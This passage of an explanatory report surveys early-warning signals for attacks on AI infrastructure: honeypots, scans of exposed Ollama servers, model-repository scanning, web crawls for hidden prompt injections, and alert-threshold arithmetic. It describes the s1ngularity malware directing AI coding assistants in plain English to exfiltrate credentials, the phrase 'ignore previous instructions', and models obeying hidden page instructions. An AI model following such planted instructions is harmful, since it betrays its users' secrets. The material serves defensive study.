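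Ollure comes in two versions. The simpler one gives every visitor the same replies. The other keeps track of each visitor until 30 minutes pass without a request, and updates the list of models when that visitor "downloads" one. It can also do simple arithmetic and repeat a word on request, because visitors kept testing for those two skills.

Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) built InferD, a broader decoy that imitates 14 services, including commercial model interfaces, servers that connect agents to tools, and LiteLLM, a gateway through which a company's software can reach many providers' models. InferD also uses prewritten replies, because a real model would cost money to run and visitors could manipulate it. It logs every command it receives but runs none of them, and the operating system blocks new outbound connections so that nobody can use the decoy to attack someone else.

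Both honeypots record the visitor's address, the time, the service requested and the content of most requests, including any embedded code. Small setup errors can ruin these records. When such software runs in a container in the usual way, every visitor appears to come from the same internal address, with no error message. Hammouchi and Lenzini had to connect InferD directly to the host's network to avoid this.

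A careful visitor can still recognise the decoy by checking its answer to a question that takes some reasoning. InferD also replies in milliseconds, which no large model could do. Even a perfect imitation would fail if an attacker told the server to contact a machine they controlled and no contact arrived.

Two security companies have run similar decoys. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* covers Ollama honeypots from late 2025, and Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* covers decoy model servers, gateways and agent software from early 2026. Elzer and colleagues also cite a shorter academic deployment called HIVE-AI.

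| Deployment | Period | Activity recorded | Source addresses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | No total reported | GreyNoise |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 60,000 checks that a server was live, and 31,000 requests for its list of models | Over 1,400 | Zenity Labs |
| InferD | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests | 2,342 | Hammouchi and Lenzini |
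| Ollure | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 290,887 interactions | 2,793 | Elzer and colleagues |
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 16,682 requests | 1,229 | Elzer and colleagues |

The totals don't measure how dangerous the internet was in each period, because a few busy addresses can dominate them. Two addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's sessions in eleven days. The results also depend on where a honeypot is located. Elzer and colleagues ran four copies of Ollure, two with a cloud provider and two on a university network. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one copy, and 8% contacted all four. An organisation with a single honeypot would miss many of the addresses that others see.

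### Telling scanning from exploitation

Scanning a server means trying to learn what it is and what it offers, while exploiting it means trying to make it do something its owner would not allow, such as reveal a password file or run a stranger's program. Zenity Labs describes scanning in stages, with visitors first checking whether the server is live and which version it runs, then finding out which models it has, and finally testing what those models can do.

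About 79% of the interactions with Ollure were only requests for information about the server or its models. Most of the rest were prompts, and more than half of those prompts were simple sums. A sum has a known answer, so it is an easy way to check that the server is running a working model.

Exploitation attempts were much rarer but easy to recognise. Some visitors asked Ollure to download a "model" whose name was a path to the server's cloud credentials. Others hid commands for mining cryptocurrency in a model's configuration file. One group tried to replace a model's instructions with a request for a bitcoin donation, signed by people who claimed to have broken in.

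Analysts have more trouble working out why someone is probing a server. Over Christmas, GreyNoise recorded 1,688 sessions in 48 hours from a campaign that tried to make servers connect to outside addresses. The technique exploits a flaw in the server, but the campaign used a public service that security researchers commonly use to confirm such flaws. GreyNoise concluded that the people behind it were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters.

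The two busiest addresses, in contrast, sent harmless prompts, such as "hi" and a question about the number of US states, to find gateways that would give them free access to commercial models. GreyNoise attributed this to a professional attacker compiling a list of targets, because both addresses had a history of exploiting other software. The inference is reasonable, but GreyNoise did not trace the probes to a later break-in, so it is unknown how much warning they gave.

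Zenity Labs classed all its traffic as reconnaissance, but one visitor also attempted to get in by guessing API keys. It tried 40 different keys, including a well-known default, while sending about 23,000 greetings to 31 models.

### Do honeypots catch only unskilled attackers?

Some security specialists doubt the value of honeypots because they mainly attract automated scanners and unskilled attackers. An attacker capable of stealing a leading developer's model weights has little reason to visit a new, unknown server.

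Most of the recorded traffic fits that description. In the InferD deployment, 71% of addresses sent a single request, and 64% of all requests asked only for the front page or the list of models. InferD also had planted credentials and could record long sessions with an agent's tools, but nobody used the credentials and no agent session went beyond the first steps. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that they had not put the credentials anywhere thieves would find them, and that skilled visitors could have spotted the decoy and left. These results are therefore weak evidence about how common skilled attackers are.

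InferD caught one sophisticated attack tool. Three addresses sent 601 requests, about 2.5% of the total, that abused a LiteLLM feature for testing connections to outside tools. The feature lets a user specify the command that starts the outside tool, and the attackers specified a program of their own. A gateway like LiteLLM is a valuable target because it holds a company's keys for many model providers.

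The program would have searched the server for about 80 named settings that often contain keys, including those for OpenAI and Anthropic. It would then have requested the server's cloud identity and used it to open password vaults. It would have sent back what it found in an ordinary reply, hidden in the description of a fake tool. A company that watched only for unusual outbound connections would have missed the theft.

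A second version of the program arrived three days after the first, with new modules for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. It contained everything in the first version, which suggests active development, though the order of arrival doesn't prove when each version was written. The program matched no known signature, but InferD flagged it with a general check for code where a request should not contain any.

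Most honeypot traffic is automated, as the objection says, but an automated attack can use a well-made tool, and a honeypot may catch that tool before it reaches a real server. Honeypots are much less useful against a thief who has chosen one company and studies it patiently.

A more realistic decoy may reveal more, though the evidence is weak. The two versions of Ollure attracted similar numbers of addresses (1,799 for the simple one and 1,859 for the one with a memory). The simple version recorded more than twice as much traffic, but the version with a memory received 3,653 requests to download models, compared with 179 for the simple one. These requests all came from just 45 addresses, so a few persistent visitors could account for the difference.

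### Counting exposed servers

Anyone can look for exposed AI servers by sending a short request to every public internet address and noting which ones answer. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for Ollama servers this way almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They asked each responding server for its software version and list of models.

Over the year, 152,137 addresses answered, but only 16,059 did so on the last day. About a quarter answered on only one day, and half answered on five days or fewer. About 10% were visible on at least 90 days.

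Published counts of exposed Ollama servers differ so much partly because some are current counts and others are totals over several months. Elzer and colleagues found nearly 20,000 on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, used Shodan data from September to mid-December 2025 and counted nearly 230,000 servers that had hosted Ollama at some point. About 113,000 of those gave the expected answers to basic queries. The larger total may include the same machine several times, since a home computer whose address changed every week would appear as 52 addresses in a year.

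Automatic installation can also inflate a count. Girnus and colleagues found more than 35,000 exposed copies of ComfyUI, an interface for image-generating models, but suspect that one cloud provider was installing it on every AI server it rented out. Scans may count honeypots too, which are designed to answer like real servers.

An exposed server may not have been compromised, and its version number shows only that it may have a known flaw. The owner may have protected the vulnerable feature in some other way. A scan also reveals little about what an attacker would gain, though it reveals more when the server lists its own functions. Girnus and colleagues found 1,467 exposed servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. Seventy of them advertised a tool for running database commands, which could let a stranger read or alter company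 records.

A falling number of vulnerable servers can be misleading too, because it may not mean that owners have heeded a warning. After Ollama's developers fixed a flaw that let users bypass authentication, the share of servers on older versions fell from 61% to 41% in two months. Xu and colleagues found that most of this change came from old servers disappearing and new ones arriving with newer software. Across five flaws, at most 2.9% of the addresses with vulnerable versions had upgraded by the end of the study. The true share of servers that upgraded may be somewhat higher, since a server that upgraded and changed its address would count as having disappeared.

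For an early warning system, the addresses are more useful than the total because they show whom to warn before an attack, provided that someone acts within days. More than half of the addresses had no registered host name, which makes their owners harder to identify. But ten hosting companies accounted for about 47% of all daily observations, and those companies know who their customers are.

### Watching model repositories and software packages

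Honeypots and exposure scans do not detect malicious models that victims choose to download, so someone has to check the public repositories where developers share models and code. A repository's operator can scan each file on upload, and security companies can scan the public collection independently.

A model file scanner first checks the format, since Pickle files can run code while some other formats hold only numbers. It can list the functions a Pickle file would call without running the file. A function that opens a network connection or starts another program is suspicious in a file that should only load weights. Package scanners look for similar behaviour in installation scripts, as well as for names that resemble those of popular packages and sudden changes of maintainer.

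These checks produce false alarms because legitimate packages also download files and start other programs. They also miss several kinds of attack. A scanner that relies on a list of dangerous functions will pass a file that uses an unlisted one. A damaged file may make the scanner stop with an error, even though Python would run the malicious instructions at the start of the file before reaching the damage. Scanners also miss a backdoor trained into a model's weights, because it is a pattern of numbers and contains no suspicious function.

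Malicious packages can also contain instructions in plain language. Girnus and colleagues describe an attack from August 2025 called s1ngularity, in which attackers compromised Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. The malware checked the victim's computer for AI coding assistants, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, then instructed them in ordinary English to search the files and send out credentials. A scanner might notice the code that started the assistant, but the search was carried out by a program the victim trusted, following a written request.

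How long a malicious item stays available depends on how quickly someone recognises it. PyTorch's maintainers warned people who had installed its test builds on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 that they might have the fake torchtriton package. This suggests about five days of exposure, though one well-known case cannot show what is typical. Removing an item does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. A scan that blocks the upload therefore protects everyone from that file, while one that finds it five days later is too late to prevent some users from downloading it.

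Some attackers avoid the monitored repositories. Ollure's visitors sent a few requests to download models from unfamiliar addresses and tried 29 times to create a model under an official model's name. If such an attempt succeeded on a real server, the altered model would exist only on that server, so repository scanners would not detect it.

### Crawling the web for hidden instructions

Attackers can plant prompt injections on web pages, a method researchers call indirect prompt injection. The text has to be on the page before an agent visits, so a crawler may find it first.

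Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They checked 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed all the matches, partly in groups of similar cases, to separate real instructions from tutorials and news articles about the subject.

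The Common Crawl search produced 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real, so an automatic warning based on these phrases alone would have been wrong more than half the time. The real matches appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 addresses searched. Khodayari and colleagues found further cases through Shodan and a similar service, Censys, bringing the total to 15,387.

The largest group of these instructions, with 8,894 cases, was meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. A second group of 4,093 was meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text from automated collection, and a third group of 3,096 was meant to detect whether a visitor was an AI. Some cases belonged to more than one group. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and most of those asked for the model's hidden instructions. Many of the people responsible were website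 owners defending their own pages.

About 70% of the injected instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as technical headers and comments. 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases, which makes the known examples easy to block. The instructions also tend to last. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

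To test whether the instructions worked, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise a sample of the pages. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, without the formatting that might have shown the instruction was hidden. In six cases, a model identified the attack but still followed the instruction. The trials tested only summaries, so they do not show how an agent with access to email or a bank account would behave.

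An attacker can easily evade a search for known phrases by using new wording or another language, or by showing the malicious page only to AI agents. The crawl also missed pages behind a login. The 13 cases of attempted data theft are therefore a minimum, and careful attackers are the most likely to be missing from the count.

Repeated crawls could provide a better signal than a single crawl because they would show which templates were spreading. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google also searched Common Crawl and reported a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure does not show how common the injections are across the web.

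### Published flaws, criminal markets and research papers

A vulnerability report can reveal a method of attack before anyone has used it. Most public reports receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Girnus and colleagues identified 2,130 AI-related entries for 2025, up 34.6% on the previous year, compared with a rise of 17.9% for all software. About half of the AI entries since 2018 concern graphics chips and their software, which many people also use for purposes other than AI.

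A new report of a flaw in an AI product is a useful warning to anyone who runs that product, but a rising total is weak evidence of more attacks. The recent growth in reported flaws in AI applications has been interpreted as evidence that attackers are following AI into everyday use, but the number of reports also depends on where researchers look. The total nearly tripled in 2021, from 194 to 539, mainly because Google had audited its own TensorFlow software.

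Bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for flaws they report, can provide an earlier signal because the manufacturer hears about a flaw before the public does. Trend Micro's programme received 35 AI-related reports, of which 23% were critical, compared with 11% of the scored AI flaws in the CVE list. The sample is small, and the company has an interest in presenting its programme as an early warning system. Trend Micro's hacking contest in Berlin added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025, and Girnus and colleagues expect this to increase the number of reported flaws.

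Attackers also read these lists. One visitor to Ollure sent a series of attacks that used CVE numbers as model names, although some of the numbers were unrelated to Ollama or did not exist. A later section covers how long defenders have between when a flaw is published and when attackers first use it.

Specialised databases of AI flaws are still small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities in the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports of concrete cases. The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it includes accidents such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attackers' methods against AI, is more useful for deciding which signals to monitor, but none of the three is likely to reveal an imminent attack.

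Criminal markets can sometimes provide early warning, for example when a seller advertises a stolen password or a new way around a model's safeguards. A developer who obtains the method can try to block it before many customers use it. However, sellers often lie. In November 2025, Trend Micro investigated a criminal language model whose seller claimed that it ran on his own machines, and found that it sent jailbreak prompts to several legitimate AI services. The investigation still revealed that criminals were abusing those services.

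Research papers can give the earliest warning. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and later researchers built standard tests for it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models. By October 2024, thousands of the web pages that Khodayari and colleagues later examined contained injections. A company that took the 2023 paper seriously could have had about a year to restrict its agents before the technique was common on the web. But readers can't learn from a paper who will attack, whom they will target or when, and criminals never adopt many of the methods that researchers publish.

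### Choosing between the sources

The table compares the sources on three points. The lead times are rough estimates, since few of the studies traced a signal to an attack on a particular victim.

| Source | Lead time | Coverage | How an attacker can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Hours to weeks before the same tool reaches another server | Mainly untargeted attacks on services the decoy imitates | Recognise the decoy and leave, or send false traffic |
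| Exposure scans | Any time before an attack, though addresses soon go out of date | Servers that answer on a known port | Set up decoys that report a false version |
| Repository monitoring | Full protection if the scan blocks the upload, otherwise none for early downloaders | Public files, especially those containing code | Use unfamiliar code, plain-language instructions or a backdoor in the weights |
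| Web crawls | Up to months before an agent reads the page | Known wording on public pages | Reword the instruction or show it only to agents |
| Vulnerability reports | Days to months, if defenders hear before attackers do | Flaws that researchers have looked for | Difficult once the manufacturer has confirmed the flaw |
| Criminal markets | Days to weeks before a buyer uses the goods | Whatever sellers choose to advertise | Post a false advertisement |
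| Research papers | Months to years | General methods, without a target or date | Difficult if others can repeat the experiment |

An organisation with little money should probably start with vulnerability reports for the products it uses and regular scans of its own network addresses. Both are cheap and lead to a definite action, such as installing an update or closing a port. A honeypot takes more work, because its owner has to sort through thousands of trivial messages, such as greetings, to find one serious attack. Most companies would do better to use findings from a specialist that runs many honeypots in different networks.

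The sources are also more useful together. InferD captured a program that steals keys from LiteLLM gateways, but the honeypot could not show who else was at risk. An exposure scan could identify LiteLLM servers whose owners should be warned, and the owners could learn from a vulnerability report which versions and settings were unsafe. They would still have to check their own logs to find out whether the program had already reached their servers.

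## Deciding when the evidence justifies a warning

Most of the signals described so far have innocent explanations, so analysts have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to warn people. If they warn on thin evidence, recipients waste time on false alarms and begin to ignore warnings, but if they wait until they are certain, the attacker may already have finished. Simple arithmetic helps with this decision, and the results are often surprising because attacks are so rare.

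### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI developer has 1,000,000 customer accounts, of which 100 belong to a distillation campaign. The base rate, or the share of all accounts that are attacking, is 0.01%. The developer's detector catches 95% of attacking accounts and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 95 attacking accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, or the share of flagged accounts that are attacking, is 95 divided by 10,094, or about 0.9%.

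Bayes' theorem gives the precision of any such detector:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. When the base rate is tiny, the false positive rate affects precision far more than the share of attacks caught. A detector that caught all 100 attackers but kept the 1% false positive rate would still have a precision of about 1%. If the developer cut the false positive rate to 0.01%, the detector would flag about 100 harmless accounts along with the 95 attackers, and precision would rise to about 49%.

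Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer networks. He imagined a small network that records 1,000,000 log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson assumed these figures instead of measuring them, but the same problem arises wherever harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

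Later measurements support him. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at a US supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, in which the detection rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps for an old system. A more accurate detector would not remove such alerts, because only someone who knows the organisation can tell that they are harmless.

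Language models that screen for attacks have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a model with a false positive rate of 0.1% will be wrong in about half the cases it flags. A single accuracy score can hide the problem. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of how well models find malicious employees in simulated company records, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B got the same score for their final verdicts. But DeepSeek had a false positive rate of 2.1% and escalated 3 people, while Llama had a rate of 81.3% and escalated 41.

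Developers can increase precision by requiring a second signal of a different kind. Suppose the detector with the 1% false positive rate uses the timing of requests, and a second check uses payment details. The second check catches 80% of attackers and flags 1% of harmless accounts. If the developer applies the second check to the 10,094 accounts already flagged, 76 attackers and about 100 harmless accounts remain, so precision rises from 0.9% to 43%. However, the developer now misses 24 attackers instead of five.

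This calculation assumes that harmless accounts flagged by the first check are no more likely than other harmless accounts to fail the second. But the software company mentioned earlier, with several accounts on one card, might fail both. Combining weak alert signals can still work well on real data. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) did this at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model detected all 592 attacks with only two false positives. Other companies' alerts may not combine as well.

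### Weighing the cost of acting against the loss

Whether to act on a warning depends on the potential loss as well as on precision. A 1% chance of losing a model's weights may justify waking an engineer at night, while a 50% chance of losing a few dollars' worth of computing time may not. Meteorologists use a cost-loss rule to make such decisions. Acting costs C whether or not the threat is real. Doing nothing costs L if the attack happens, or p × L on average, where p is the probability of an attack. Acting is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than C / L.

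Suppose that suspending and investigating an account costs $20,000 in staff time and lost business, and prevents a loss of $2,000,000 if the account is being used for an attack. The threshold for acting is then a 1% probability of attack ($20,000 / $2,000,000).

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking accounts flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 9,999 | About 100 |
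| Precision | 0.94% | 48.7% |
| Average loss prevented per flag | $18,800 | $974,000 |
| Cost of acting per flag | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Act on a flag alone? | No, but only just | Yes |

The rule allows a manager to act on flags from the second detector even though slightly more than half of them are wrong. A manager who acted only on flags that were "more likely than not" correct would ignore them, at an average cost of almost $1 million per flag.

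The loss has to be the amount that this particular action would prevent. If the 100 accounts in a distillation campaign together cause $2,000,000 of damage, stopping one saves only about $20,000, so a $20,000 investigation of a single account is never worthwhile. But an identity check that costs $20 would have a threshold of 0.1%, which even the first detector exceeds, so weak evidence can justify a cheap precaution when it wouldn't justify an expensive one.

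The rule also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If acting prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 2%. The rule further assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average costs, but a company that the loss would bankrupt has good reason to act at a lower probability. And if the company that must issue the warning bears the cost while other companies would suffer the loss, it has a financial reason to stay silent.

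The simple rule also assumes that the analyst must warn now or never. Often the analyst can wait for more evidence, which is sensible if another hour of logs would settle the question but dangerous if an attacker is already exfiltrating the model weights. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is expensive, or ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.

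### How confident to be in the probability

Analysts often attach a confidence level, such as low, moderate or high, to their judgements. This level describes how good the evidence for an estimate is and how much new information might change it. Confidence is different from probability, so an analyst can have high confidence that the chance of an attack is only 5%.

The base rate is usually the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody knows how many attackers have gone unnoticed. If the developer in the example had 10 attacking accounts instead of 100, the second detector's precision would fall from 49% to about 9%. With 1,000, it would be about 90%. The developer should have low confidence in any single figure, but high confidence that the probability is above the 1% threshold. For the first detector, the same base rates give a precision between 0.1% and 9%. That range includes the threshold,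 so the decision depends on the base rate, which the developer doesn't know. In that case, it is worth reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts to get a better estimate.

An analyst's confidence is a poor substitute for checking the evidence. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts six cases from the analysts' own security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks. The analysts correctly separated real problems from false alarms in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence indicated whose explanations were accurate. The study was small and covered only one centre, but it suggests that a second person should review the evidence before an important warning goes out, because an analyst who judges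 an alarm correctly may still be wrong about what the recipients need to fix.

### Detecting a gradual change

Some campaigns never produce a dramatic day. A cumulative sum can detect them by adding up small daily excesses until they become hard to dismiss:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of suspicious events on day t, and k is an allowance somewhat above the normal number. The sum S starts at zero and cannot fall below it. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a chosen limit, h.

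Suppose a developer normally sees 10 failed attempts a day to extract a model's hidden reasoning, and the number rises to 16. The developer has set k at 13, halfway between the normal rate and the rate it wants to detect, so S grows by 3 a day. The alarm comes once S exceeds h, which happens on day 6 if h is 15 and on day 11 if h is 30.

An alarm based on single days would not detect this change well. If events occur independently at a steady average of 10 a day, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, and a day with 16 or more events occurs by chance about once every three weeks. The cumulative sum is less sensitive to isolated bad days. One day with 25 events would raise S from zero to 12, and four normal days would bring it back to zero without an alarm.

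A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but delays the warning, by five days in this example. Developers can choose h by running the calculation on last year's records and counting the false alarms each limit would have caused. They also have to update k as the business grows. If the number of customers rose by 40%, the normal count might rise from 10 to 14, and S would eventually trigger an alarm without an attack.

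A patient attacker can exploit regular updates. Axelsson warns that if a detector learns from past activity, an attacker may train it to accept an attack as normal. Someone who increases their daily requests by one each week could raise the "normal" level until the real campaign no longer stands out. As a precaution, analysts can compare current activity with a fixed period in the past as well as with the previous month.

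An attacker who knows or guesses k can stay below it. At a steady 12 events a day, S would never leave zero. But that rate gives the attacker only two extra attempts a day instead of six, so the campaign takes three times as long. The delay can help against distillation, since the model may be out of date by the time the attacker has enough answers. It helps less against weight theft, because copying the weights slowly still yields the same weights. An attacker in a hurry can instead divide the work among several targets, so that no single company sees much of it.

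### Combining counts from several companies

Suppose three AI companies each expect 10 suspicious events a week, and each sees 14. In a Poisson model, the standard deviation, which measures normal variation, is the square root of the expected number, or about 3.2 for each company. The excess of 4 events is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations. A company would see 14 or more events by chance in roughly one week out of seven, so its count alone would not justify a warning.

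Together, the companies expected 30 events and saw 42. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of 30, or about 5.5, so the excess of 12 is about 2.2 standard deviations. A total this high would occur by chance about once in 45 weeks. The expected count tripled, but normal variation grew only by the square root of three, which is why a small excess is easier to see in pooled data. (A later section covers the bodies that collect such data.)

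This is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence for a public warning. A body tracking 50 indicators would expect about one false alarm of this size every week.

The calculation also depends on the companies' harmless events being independent. They aren't if a new research paper prompts security researchers to test all three companies in the same week, or if the companies use the same detection software and a faulty update makes it flag ordinary customers. If r is the correlation between each pair of companies' counts, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is 30 + 60r. The same excess is then only about 1.5 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.3 if it is perfect, in which case the pooled data are no more informative than one company's.

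The way companies share data can also create a false excess. If one customer's traffic passes through two companies, both may report the same event. If companies send figures only in weeks that worry them, the total will look high even when nothing unusual is happening. Companies should therefore report every week.

Pooling can also hide an attack on a single company. If one company sees 22 events and the other two see 10 each, the total is again 42, or 2.2 standard deviations above normal, but the targeted company's own count is 3.8 standard deviations above normal. Companies that share data should keep testing their own counts.

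### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many alarms that they stop examining them properly. If checking a flagged account takes ten minutes, one person would need about 210 working days to check the 10,094 flags from the first detector and about four to check the 195 from the second.

The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had a security team of nine and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. Since 2020, the centre has used software to automatically block the addresses involved in some of these alerts. Yang and colleagues also mention the data breach at Target, a US retailer, where security software raised alerts beforehand but the security team did not act on them.

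How many false alarms people will tolerate is uncertain. When Axelsson wrote his paper, no one had run experiments on this question in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators at places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before it was wrong half the time. By that standard, even the second detector in the example has too many false alarms, although the cost-loss rule strongly favours acting on it. However, Yang and colleagues cite interviews with 18 SOC staff who complained about the number of alerts but were not concerned about false positives. Later interviews suggested that staff saw most of these as benign triggers. A correct alert with a known explanation may damage trust less than one that makes no sense, but it still takes time to check.

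Attackers can also exploit alert fatigue. Axelsson repeats old advice that burglars should break in while a building is in normal use, because guards are used to false alarms then and are less likely to respond. An online attacker could trigger hundreds of harmless alerts before the real attempt.

One common solution is to rank alerts and check only as many as the staff can handle. But the cutoff then depends on the size of the team instead of the potential loss. If many unchecked alerts are above the cost-loss threshold, the company should hire more people or find a cheaper way to check them.

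Lowering the threshold would not reveal every attack either. The network alerts could not have detected four of 11 successful attacks on the supercomputing centre during the study period. To detect such attacks, a company needs a different source of signals, such as logs from the computers themselves.

### Can anyone forecast attacks?

The methods above depend on suspicious activity that has already reached a company. Forecasters try to predict attacks earlier, from what people write and do elsewhere. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, funded research on such forecasting from 2016 to 2019. Rahmer's *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Program Overview* gave the aim as forecasting and detecting attacks "hours to weeks earlier than existing methods".

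One system built for the programme searched more than 400 criminal forums and marketplaces for mentions of known software flaws. *DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system learned rules linking these discussions to later attacks on two companies. For example, a rule might give a 40–50% chance that a company would receive a malicious email exactly three days after a forum mentioned Debian, an operating system.

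For one of the companies, a defence contractor, the system issued 174 warnings between July and September 2017. Of these, 41 (about 24%) matched attacks that the company recorded. The company recorded 113 attacks in all, so the system predicted about 36% of them. In 14 of 17 comparisons across both companies, the system did better than random warnings issued at the historical rate. Almukaynizi and colleagues report that warnings came three days before attacks on average, but they evaluated their own system.

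These results are better than chance, but the attacks were mostly routine: malicious emails, malware on staff computers and visits to dangerous websites, all of which the companies' security products had already detected. A company that blocks malicious emails every week gains little from knowing that another will probably arrive on Thursday. The results don't show that the system could have predicted a rare, carefully planned theft.

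A team at the University of Southern California tested 285 outside signals in *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (Goyal, Hossain and colleagues, 2018). The signals included how often words such as "ransomware" appeared in blogs, tweets and criminal forums. The best signals improved predictions, but they differed between the two companies studied. With so many candidates, some will fit past attacks by luck. Flaws in Red Hat software, for instance, helped predict attacks on one of the companies, although both used Microsoft products. Honeypot traffic was the least useful source, but the team started collecting it several months late. In two of six tests with the simpler of the team's two models, no outside signal beat a forecast based only on the company's own past attacks.

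Rahmer told Daly (2019) that social media signals were promising but individually weak, and that the teams were still working out how to combine them. An earlier IARPA programme had done better with events such as protests. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) reports a precision of 87% and an average lead time of almost ten days by its third year. People planning a cyber attack try to avoid the publicity that protest organisers usually want.

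The evidence is more hopeful when researchers look back from known attacks. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) examined 117 public signals that preceded or coincided with attacks on critical infrastructure and found a median lead time of 23 days. Sixteen days before the 2021 attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline, a security firm published a report on how the DarkSide ransomware group recruited partners and operated. But such a report doesn't name the victim or the date. For the 2023 attack on the file transfer program MOVEit, the study found no warning even a day ahead.

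### Why forecasts of rare attacks are hard to score

In 2022 and 2023, the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament asked members of the public to predict events such as a cyberattack on satellite navigation systems. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) reports that 30 of the 31 yes-or-no questions ended in "no". The forecasters gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% on 28 questions, two fewer than they would have got right by answering "no" every time.

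The tournament's scoring system gave 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a correct forecast made with certainty, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The forecasters' median prediction scored 0.43 on average, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.64. Someone who answered "10%" to all 31 questions would have scored about 0.75, beating both forecasts without ever giving a warning. The published averages include one additional question, which makes little difference.

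Forecasts of small probabilities also take a long time to test. In the earlier example, a company should act if the chance of an attack is 2% but not if it is 0.5%. A forecaster who correctly says "1%" a hundred times will see one attack on average, but will see two or more about a quarter of the time by chance. Several years of forecasts might not reveal whether the true probability was above or below the threshold.

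The record of what happened may be unreliable too. Rahmer told Daly that security staff relied heavily on subjective judgement to classify attacks, which made it hard to set a standard for scoring the CAUSE forecasts. In the White Hat tournament, six of the 43 questions had no clear answer, in some cases because a company had stopped publishing the relevant statistic.

A warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm. If a developer cancels a stolen password after a warning and the thief gives up, the records show no attack. Forecasters can reduce this problem by counting near misses, such as a later attempt to use the cancelled password, but only if the developer keeps logging failed attempts.

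## What a warning contains and how it is matched and handled

A warning has to give recipients enough detail to check their own systems. An engineer with 400 model files on a server can do little if told only that someone is distributing malicious models. The engineer also needs to know what the sender saw, how confident the sender is, who is exposed, what to search for, what to do, and whether they are allowed to share the warning with colleagues or suppliers.

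### A sample warning

The warning below is invented. It concerns a malicious model file of the kind that repository scanners look for.

| Field | Text of the warning |
|---|---|
| Handling | TLP:AMBER. You may share this within your organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves. |
| What we saw | A Pickle file in the repository examplelab/invoice-reader runs code when someone loads it. The code sends the machine's cloud access keys to an outside server. |
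| Who is exposed | Anyone who has loaded the file since 27 February. Downloading it does not run the code. |
| Confidence | High that the file steals keys, because we ran it on an isolated machine. Low that it comes from the group behind an earlier malicious package. |
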